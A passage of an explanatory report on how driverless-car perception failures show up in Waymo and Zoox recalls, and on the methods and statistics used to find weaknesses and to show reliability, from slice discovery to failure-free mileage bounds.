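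In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to review whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. If the regulator had counted 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the year after it, for example, 60 percent would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. The real totals are confidential, according to the reading of the regulator's document in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

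### Closed lanes, hand signals, water and smoke

The public record does not show whether Waymo's freeway failures came from perception, planning or both. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to wrongly giving priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open whether a car missed the cones or detected them but gave priority to another hazard. However, according to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, which points more towards perception. The software update addressed both possibilities.

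All of Waymo's driverless cars had that update by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November while still working on a remedy.

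One car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls being confused by this manoeuvre too, but staying behind the police car out of common sense. A system could detect and track the police car perfectly and still fail here if it doesn't represent what the weaving means.

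Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It had finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November, before the filing. In the collision that led to the recall, a car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. No detector could have found the hidden officer in that image, so missing them is not a detection error in the usual sense. The system has to retain the last instruction while the officer is out of sight. The Uber software also lost information it had already obtained, though for a different reason.

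In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This is the clearest case of correct perception followed by a wrong action. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which narrowed their operational design domain but did not repair the system.

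Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). "Confused" could mean that smoke hides an obstacle from a sensor, that it resembles an obstacle, or that the planner responds badly to smoke the sensors have identified correctly. NHTSA has investigated Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, where a perception failure is easier to suspect.

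### Familiar objects in unfamiliar circumstances

Almost everything in these cases was ordinary, including the school buses and traffic cones. A training set for driving contains many pedestrians and bicycles, but few people pushing a bicycle across a dark road with no crosswalk. Waymo's earlier recalls fit the same pattern, as they concerned the movement of a towed vehicle and the response to poles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Vehicles usually travel in the direction they point, but a towed vehicle may not. A test that scored detection separately for each type of object could have given good results for almost everything in these cases.

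Developers also discovered most of the problems only after extensive use. The filing on construction zones covers software dating back to March 2022, but the earliest event it lists is from April 2026. The school-bus behaviour appeared within about a week after the release was widely deployed, but Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week. A test programme with 100 cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would take more than three months to drive that far.

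Repairs were also hard to verify. Engineers can replay a known incident to confirm that the new software handles it, but this tests only the circumstances they already understand. When Uber replayed the Tempe crash, its revised system classified Herzberg correctly and braked in time. Waymo's school-bus fix may well have corrected the behaviour described in the filing, but a wrong answer from a remote assistant led to the same violation. For closed lanes, neither the measures taken after April nor the June update was enough.

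### What the counts can and cannot measure

News reports give different numbers of vehicles for these recalls, mainly because NHTSA's documents count different groups at different times.

| Document | Vehicles | Group counted |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | about 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate for Waymo's fifth-generation system |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | driverless cars with the fifth-generation system |
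| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | driverless cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |
| Construction-zone recall, July 2026 | 3,871 | fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | cars under review |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | driverless cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |

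The regulator's first estimate was about a third too low. The query probably covers fewer cars than the December recall because some have since left the fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 vehicles for the latest recalls. That figure matches the July filing and was probably carried over from it, so the 4,488 that Rivers gives is the better number.

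Measuring how often a system fails requires counting both its failures and its opportunities to fail, and none of these figures does that. Waymo's filings put the share of cars with the defect at 100 percent because all the cars in a recall run the affected software. For the school buses, the 12 citations came over about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, but a car can make this error only when it meets a stopped school bus. If that happens once in 100,000 miles, there were about 140 encounters, and 8 or 9 percent of them led to a citation. If it happens once in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1 percent did. The number of encounters is not public, and a low overall crash rate, such as Waymo reports for its fleet, cannot replace it.

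The number of failures is also uncertain. Austin's figures come from cameras on its school buses, so a district without cameras would record fewer violations by the same cars. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, according to Education Week, a period that began three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo's engineers found the problem while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some cars had passed buses before the increase, for other reasons.

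Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. In 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise car, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that Cruise's poor initial response contributed to the loss of its licence there. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. The pedestrian's injuries and the car's recordings made the omission detectable. If a car fails to register a child on an empty street but happens to pass at a safe distance, outsiders have no evidence of the failure to find.

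## Can weaknesses be found by looking for them?

Some failures go undetected on the road, so developers have to look for them before deployment. They can sort a model's test errors into groups, examine what its answers depend on, measure how much their tests cover, or generate scenes meant to make it fail. These searches have exposed real weaknesses. When a search finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the search may have been weak or aimed at the wrong place.

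### Sorting errors into groups

A list of 10,000 missed objects is little use to an engineer. A description such as "bicycles partly hidden by a person" is more useful, because it indicates which images to collect. Slice discovery methods try to produce such descriptions when nobody has recorded what each image shows. They look for a group of images Φ within a dataset D that people can describe and on which the model f does much worse than usual:

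accuracy of f on D − accuracy of f on Φ > τ,

where τ is often 20 percentage points.

Some methods group images first and describe the groups afterwards. Domino (2022) uses CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, where a photograph lies close to captions that fit it. Domino clusters images that are close together in this space and that the tested model gets wrong in similar ways, then looks for phrases near each cluster. The phrases can be nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

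Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, tag the images before looking for weaknesses. A multimodal model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, then tags every image with them. A program then checks the score for each combination of tags. With 30 attributes and four possible tags for each, there are about 260,000 combinations of three tags. To save time, the program drops every combination found in fewer than ten images, along with all narrower versions of it, since adding a tag can't make a group larger.

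On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, HiBug2 found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices for each of four detectors. Some of these slices may look weak only by chance. If a model is right on 80 percent of images, a random group of ten has a 12 percent chance of scoring 60 percent or less, so about 1,200 of 10,000 such groups would look weak by chance. But at least some of the slices were informative. Fine-tuning one detector on 500 extra images chosen from its weakest slices raised its average precision from 0.651 to 0.683, while randomly chosen images raised it only to 0.655.

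Tags describe some situations badly. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify what hides the bicycle. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes full hypotheses about where errors occur, drawing some from general knowledge and some from descriptions of the dataset. A second model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis. The method keeps the hypothesis if errors are more frequent among objects that fit it better.

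*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts concepts, such as a bird's size, and then derives its answer from them. It groups the network's errors by the concepts that caused them. In one group, the network mistook landbirds for waterbirds because it had wrongly classified them as medium-sized, and about 94 percent of medium-sized birds were waterbirds.

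Researchers compare these methods on weaknesses they already know about. For each known weak slice, they find the method's best-matching slice, take its ten highest-ranked examples, and calculate what share belong to the known slice. One benchmark is Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the weak slices are waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. Another is the set of detection errors that Zhang and colleagues collected from street scenes, everyday photographs and pictures of faces.

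| Method | Detection errors, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Waterbirds, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Waterbirds, tested by Konforti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | not reported | 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 | not reported | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| GH-ESD | 0.73 | 1.00 | not reported |
| CB-SLICE | not reported | not reported | 0.78 to 0.83 |

Domino's score on Waterbirds ranges from 0.53 to 1.00, so the set-up can matter as much as the method. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where birds on the wrong background are rare. The benchmark's official validation set lacks this imbalance, which may explain part of the difference.

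The detection benchmark also makes the search easier than it would be in practice. Three researchers defined 21 types of detection failure, and Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside those types with the correct answer. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether a method finds failures that the researchers missed. Hypotheses written from general knowledge scored 0.62 alone, compared with 0.21 for those derived from the dataset and 0.73 for both together, so most of the success came from difficulties that a language model could have guessed without looking at the data.

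### Whether the groups help people

An engineer still has to draw the right conclusion from a slice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. Each student examined 12 slices, which were groups of images in which a network had often missed an object, and described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

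When the groups were random collections of errors, 35 percent of the descriptions were correct. The figure was 49 percent for a method called PlaneSpot and 73 percent for another called Domino, but only Domino's improvement over the random groups was statistically significant. Even with Domino, engineers relying on the descriptions would have looked for a weakness that was absent or much smaller than they thought in more than a quarter of cases.

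Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect the reason is that the methods select for errors. Suppose a network finds 900 of 1,000 giraffes standing in front of trees. A method could still fill a group with 20 of the 100 giraffes the network missed, and a viewer would conclude that trees are the problem. The remedy is to test the description on new images, including ones the network gets right. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, the researchers could not find the 15 matching images they required for this test.

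None of these methods can find a slice that is absent from the data, such as pedestrians in snow if nobody photographed any. They may also be inconclusive when a slice has few examples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the hypothesis about cars heavily hidden by trees remained undecided because too few images fitted it. HiBug2 predicts further weak slices by swapping a tag in a known weak slice for a similar one. The detector YOLOv8 scored 64.6 percent lower than usual on slices predicted this way. Developers can use these predictions to decide what to photograph next, but they still need the photographs to confirm the weakness.

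### Looking at what drives an answer

Slice discovery starts from errors, so it misses a shortcut that gives right answers throughout the test set. Explanation tools can be applied to correct answers too. The most familiar is the saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it affects the network's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score S for a class would change if the pixel value x changed slightly. For a network that computed S = 5x₁ + 0.1x₂, the first pixel would be bright and the second almost dark.

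A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

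The maps that failed these tests resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. People expect the evidence for a bird to be in the part of the image that shows the bird, so a map that traces the bird's outline looks right to them.

Passing these tests is not enough to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to train networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on its cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and required its answer to switch to the class linked to that cue more than 85 percent of the time.

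The maps usually marked the tag when an image contained it. Maps of images without the tag gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, and a developer who did not suspect the tag would have no reason to select images with it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

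The same researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend deploying a network that classifies dog breeds. People who saw only its predictions gave the network with a shortcut a median rating of 4. Three kinds of explanation each lowered this to 3, which is still not a rejection. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only one kind of explanation led them to reject the network, with a median of 2. That explanation measures how strongly a network depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already have a suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, a 2022 paper that proposes another way to compare explanations, argues that some may be effective against unknown shortcuts after all.

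### Newer ways to look inside

Some newer tools generate their own hypotheses about what a model relies on. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), a multimodal language model runs experiments on vision models. It proposes a cue that a vision model may rely on, generates or edits images to add or remove that cue, and measures how the vision model's score changes. It then tests its conclusion on newly generated images and starts again if the scores don't fit.

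The agent found that a YOLOv8 detector trained for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, a previously unreported dependence. Such a detector would be weakest at detecting people who cross elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe. If ten rounds are unsuccessful, the agent still reports its best guess, so a developer has to check how well the conclusion did in its test. Li and colleagues also evaluated the agent on 130 models with known dependences. They built these models by lowering a detector's score whenever a chosen cue was missing, which probably makes the cue easier to isolate than one a network has learned.

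Other tools examine a network's internal activity. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity using thousands of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each unit corresponds to something a person can recognise, and they interpret a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied this method to an object detector and found a unit that responded to hands. The unit affected predictions of knives and phones even when no such object was present or clearly visible.

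Inspecting thousands of network components by hand is slow. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use CLIP to label them automatically. They compare the labels with lists of valid and spurious concepts, and treat components that match neither list as unexpected. The unexpected components are the useful ones for finding shortcuts nobody has thought of, but a person still has to judge them.

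Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate that judgement. They flag a feature if the network relies on it heavily for a class but it rarely appears with that class in a broad collection of images. Their method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which an earlier study had found. In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, switching off features tied to the background raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48 to 71 percent and lowered accuracy for landbirds on land from 98 to 95 percent.

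Their rule counts a feature as genuine if it is both influential and common. It could therefore count a chest drain as a genuine feature of pneumothorax on images like those Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, where most patients with the condition had one. To flag the drain as spurious, the developer would need images taken before patients were treated.

These tools improve on saliency maps because they can suggest a cue that no person has named. Most of the evidence for them still concerns shortcuts that researchers planted or already knew about, so the share of unsuspected shortcuts the tools would find is unknown.

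### Measuring what the tests cover

Programmers often measure how much of their code the tests run, since a test cannot expose an error in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore*, by Pei and colleagues (2017), introduced a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen threshold.

High neuron coverage is easy to reach. If each neuron responds to a random tenth of all images, 100 images will leave only about 27 neurons in a million inactive (0.9¹⁰⁰). The measure also ignores combinations. A network may respond correctly to bicycles and to pedestrians, and so activate all the relevant neurons, but fail when a pedestrian pushes a bicycle.

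In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a set of tests. They generated test images with and without an incentive to activate more neurons. Test sets with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects, contain less natural images and produce answers more skewed towards particular classes. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that the tests were thorough.

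Developers can instead measure coverage of the operational design domain by counting the tests for each combination of conditions, such as heavily occluded pedestrians at night. A combination with no tests is a gap that a safety engineer can understand and fill. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) combine this idea with slice discovery in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. Experts choose the dimensions, CLIP labels each object along them, and a search finds the combinations with the highest error rates.

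The automatic labels contain errors, which can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 40 percent of hidden pedestrians and 10 percent of the rest. If only half of those that CLIP labels as hidden really are, the miss rate in that group will be 25 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of those it labels as visible are visible, so the miss rate there is 13 percent. A developer who has measured the accuracy of the labels can recover the true rate:

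(0.25 × 0.9 − 0.13 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.40.

This assumes that the detector's errors are independent of CLIP's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the errors are sometimes dependent, and added correction terms for that case.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible, since ten conditions with four values each have more than a million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values, but they may miss a failure that needs three or four conditions together, such as a person with a bicycle in the dark away from a crosswalk. Testing a combination also doesn't prove that the model handles every case of it, because the same conditions can produce very different images.

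### Steering a simulation towards failure

A simulator can produce scenes that nobody has photographed, and its software already has the location of every object. Drawing scenes at random is inefficient, though, because random simulations usually miss rare failures, just as random test images miss rare conditions.

A steered search uses each result to choose the next scene. It needs a score that shows how close the system came to failing, because a pass alone doesn't show which scene to try next. One option is the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian minus the distance it needs to stop. If this margin is 36 metres in clear daylight and 17 metres in low sun, the search tries more scenes with low sun and varies the pedestrian's clothing or position. It continues until the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

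*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes such searches on agents that navigate mazes. The agents matched human performance on average, and random sampling almost never produced a maze that they regularly failed. A steered search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Some of the mazes it found stayed just as difficult after the researchers had removed many of the walls.

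A search steered toward scenes where the model performs worse can miss a failure if the model performs as usual on similar scenes. Such isolated failures are plausible, since shifting an image by one pixel can change a perception model's output. Because the search targets failures, the share of its scenes where the model fails does not measure how often the model would fail in use.

### Checking answers without labels

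Testers can sometimes test a model on real images without the correct answers that a simulator would supply. A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the model's outputs before and after the change are consistent with that effect.

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian between columns 300 and 360 of an unlabelled street picture 1,280 pixels wide. If a tester mirrors the picture left to right, the pedestrian should be between columns 920 and 980. If the detector now finds nobody there, at least one of its two outputs is wrong. The tester can repeat this on millions of images and check only those where the outputs disagree.

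*DeepTest* (Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied such checks to networks that steer a car. Adding synthetic rain or fog to a picture should hardly change the steering angle, but *DeepTest* found thousands of cases in which it changed too much. These checks are valid only if the expected relation is true. It may not be if mirroring a picture reverses the text on a road sign, or if the added fog is thick enough to hide a pedestrian even from a human driver.

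Matching results on a picture and its mirror image are weaker evidence that a detector works than differing results are that it has a fault. A detector that misses the pedestrian in both pictures passes the test, and so does one that relies on a crosswalk to detect pedestrians, because the crosswalk is still in the mirrored picture.

### Simulated failures and real ones

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator, because a detector can react to the texture of rendered skin or rain in ways it never would to the real thing. A simulator can also miss a real weakness, which is more dangerous. If it leaves out lens glare, for example, it cannot reveal that glare causes the detector to fail. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated scenarios with a real car on a test track. Scenarios that were safe in simulation mostly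 stayed safe on the track, while unsafe ones often, but not always, led to unsafe behaviour there. Simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests but could not replace them.

Generative simulators, which learn from recorded driving instead of relying on hand-built scenery, produce more realistic images. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025), for example, generates video for several of a car's cameras at once and lets developers set the weather and the positions of other vehicles. This makes rare scenes easy to produce, but the generator had the fewest real examples of those scenes to learn from. It may also draw a different scene from the one requested. If a developer asks for a pedestrian in fog and the generator leaves the pedestrian out, a detector that correctly reports no pedestrian will appear to have missed one.

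Gannamaneni and colleagues search existing test images partly because generated ones could introduce a bias of this kind. A developer who uses generated images can check a sample by hand and try to reproduce the important failures with a real camera. This can identify failures that occur only in simulation, but it cannot reveal real failures that the simulator missed. To find those, the developer has to test real versions of scenes that the model passed in simulation.

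### When a search finds nothing

One confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists, however poor the search that found it. When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that seemed robust against weak attacks had almost zero accuracy against stronger ones.

Developers can test a search for weaknesses by planting some and counting how many it finds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a detector depends on a background cue, and a search has found 90 percent of planted cues of this type. If the search finds nothing in the detector, the probability falls to about 9 percent, but only if a real dependence would be as easy to find as a planted one. The search does not change the probability that the detector fails in snow, which is a different type of weakness.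 A search that finds nothing can support a safety claim about the images, conditions and types of weakness it covered, provided the developer reports how many planted weaknesses it missed.

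## How much failure-free testing would be enough?

A search for failures covers only the weaknesses it was built to find, while tests drawn at random from the conditions of use cover every kind of weakness in proportion to how often it causes failures. Passing all the random tests therefore puts an upper limit on the system's overall failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, a tester can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. The limit is the value of p that solves

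(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Suppose a detector finds the wheelchair user in all 20 test images that show one. The rule gives an upper limit of 15 percent on its miss rate, and the exact equation gives 13.9 percent, so the detector could still miss about one wheelchair user in seven. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 such images and no misses.

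### From images to miles

For a driverless car, the trial can be a mile of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many failure-free miles a fleet would need by rearranging the equation above as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Crashes injured 77 people per 100 million miles, so the equivalent test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet would drive in two months.

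Every death during the test raises the distance needed to support the same claim.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

A safe fleet can easily fail the version of the test that allows no deaths. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would have a 74 percent chance of none.

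Small improvements take much longer to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate needs to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Even these figures are based on a fixed human rate, although that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

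### Targets that testing cannot reach

Matching the safety of human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 traffic deaths a year. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, a judgement about what the public would tolerate.

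They also consider a more modest target of one death per billion miles. At 25 miles per hour, a billion miles takes 40 million hours, so this target is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Their report gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 16 times too high, probably because of a mistake in inverting 4 × 10⁷ hours. A car 100 to 1,000 times safer than human drivers would cause 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. That is close to the limit of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft.

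In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed why testing alone cannot establish such rates. If a flight computer has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

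A clean record also predicts surprisingly little. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), are the source of a rule that Bloomfield and Rushby repeat. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. To see why, suppose that every failure rate λ was equally plausible before the test. After n clean hours, the probability density of λ is n·e^(−nλ), so the chance of m more clean hours is

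∫ n·e^(−nλ) · e^(−mλ) dλ = n/(n + m).

For m = n this is one half, and for m = 10n it is 9 percent. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way would take around a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. A computer can run through decades' worth of such inputs quickly, so in their example a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. Testing a medical imaging model can't be sped up in the same way, even if it reads only a few scans an hour, because each test needs a different patient and a confirmed diagnosis. If five in 1,000 people screened have a disease, collecting 3,000 cases means screening about 600,000 people.

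### Frames are not independent trials

A high frame rate does not solve the shortage of trials, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss them in the next, so the 36,000 frames that a camera records in an hour at ten frames a second amount to far fewer independent trials.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, and the car is in danger if it misses the same person in ten consecutive frames. Let q be the probability of a miss when the previous frame was also a miss. The probability that ten given frames are all misses is then

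0.001 × q⁹.

For the same frame-level score of 99.9 percent, the result depends heavily on q. If the misses are independent, q is 0.001 and the result is 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible. If q is 0.5, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If q is 0.99, because the misses have a lasting cause such as dark clothing against a dark wall, the result is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, almost the same as the probability of a single miss.

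A failure-free test also proves less when errors persist from frame to frame. Suppose a detector makes no errors on a million frames that show 1,000 different pedestrians. If the frames were independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be three in a million. But if the detector tends to find or miss a person throughout an encounter, the test contains only about 1,000 trials, and the limit is three in 1,000. Developers should therefore count encounters instead of frames, and even encounters can be related if they come from one street on one afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that failures in consecutive tests require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

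Independent encounters can still differ in difficulty. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, criticise the common practice of estimating a single failure probability from all field data. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate record for each. The overall failure probability is then Σ P(s) · P(failure | s), where s is a situation. On a detector trained with street scenes, the separate records revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that the single estimate had hidden. However, every situation needs its own trials. With eight situations and a target of one miss in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 failure-free encounters in each situation, or 24,000 in total, and collecting them for the rarest situation may take years.

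### What prior confidence buys

Aircraft makers establish very low failure rates because their engineers have checked the requirements, design and code, which gives them reason to expect the software to work before anyone tests it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with test results, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything the engineers have not established.

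Suppose engineers are 95 percent confident that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, it fails at an unknown rate λ. After n clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next m hours is at most

max over λ of 0.05·e^(−λn)·(1 − e^(−λm)) / (0.95 + 0.05·e^(−λn)).

For m = n, the chance of a failure is 1.3 percent, so the chance of another n clean hours is almost 99 percent instead of 50. For m = 10n, the chance of a failure is only 3.6 percent, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby write that n clean hours make another 10n likely. But most of this assurance comes from the prior. Even without testing, the engineers would have been 95 percent confident that the software would never fail.

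Nobody can expect driving software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a weaker kind of prior, in which the failure rate is below some value g with probability θ. Suppose a company has confidence θ that its cars cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining probability belongs to cars only just more dangerous than human drivers, since a clean test is least able to rule those out. If H is the human death rate and g is H/100, the company needs

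n = ln(19·(1 − θ)/θ) / (H − g)

miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence before the test (percent) | Miles without a death (millions) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 273 |
| 80 | 144 |
| 90 | 69 |
| 95 | 0 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares the figure of 69 million miles with RAND's 275 million. But this reduction depends on there being no deaths during testing. In the study's scenario with 43 deaths, about the number expected in RAND's 5-billion-mile example, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

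It's hard to see how a company could justify 90 percent confidence instead of 80, yet the higher figure cuts the required testing by 75 million miles. For conventional software, the confidence comes from understanding why the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for this method, because nobody understands a trained network in that way. A developer could point to simulations, searches for weaknesses and the record of earlier versions. This evidence is relevant, but someone has to convert it into a confidence figure, and the table shows that a generous figure can remove the need for any testing.

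Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how to spread the testing out. A maker with few units in service needs confidence only for those units' first year, perhaps 100,000 hours, and can use that year's experience to support confidence in the next. This is the reasoning behind staged release.

### Testing dangerous scenes more often

Random tests spend most of their time on scenes where nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling includes dangerous scenes more often than they occur in use, then corrects for this when calculating the failure rate:

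p̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢFᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Here N is the number of tests, and Fᵢ is 1 if the system fails in scene xᵢ and 0 if it does not. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that scene in ordinary use, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability in the tests. A scene that is 1,000 times as likely in the tests as in ordinary use therefore gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose rainy crossings after dark make up one in 10,000 ordinary scenes. A tester runs a detector on 500 of them and on 500 scenes drawn from ordinary traffic. The detector fails in 50 of the rainy crossings and in none of the other scenes. Each rainy crossing has a weight of about 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. Random testing would need about 100,000 scenes on average to produce one such failure.

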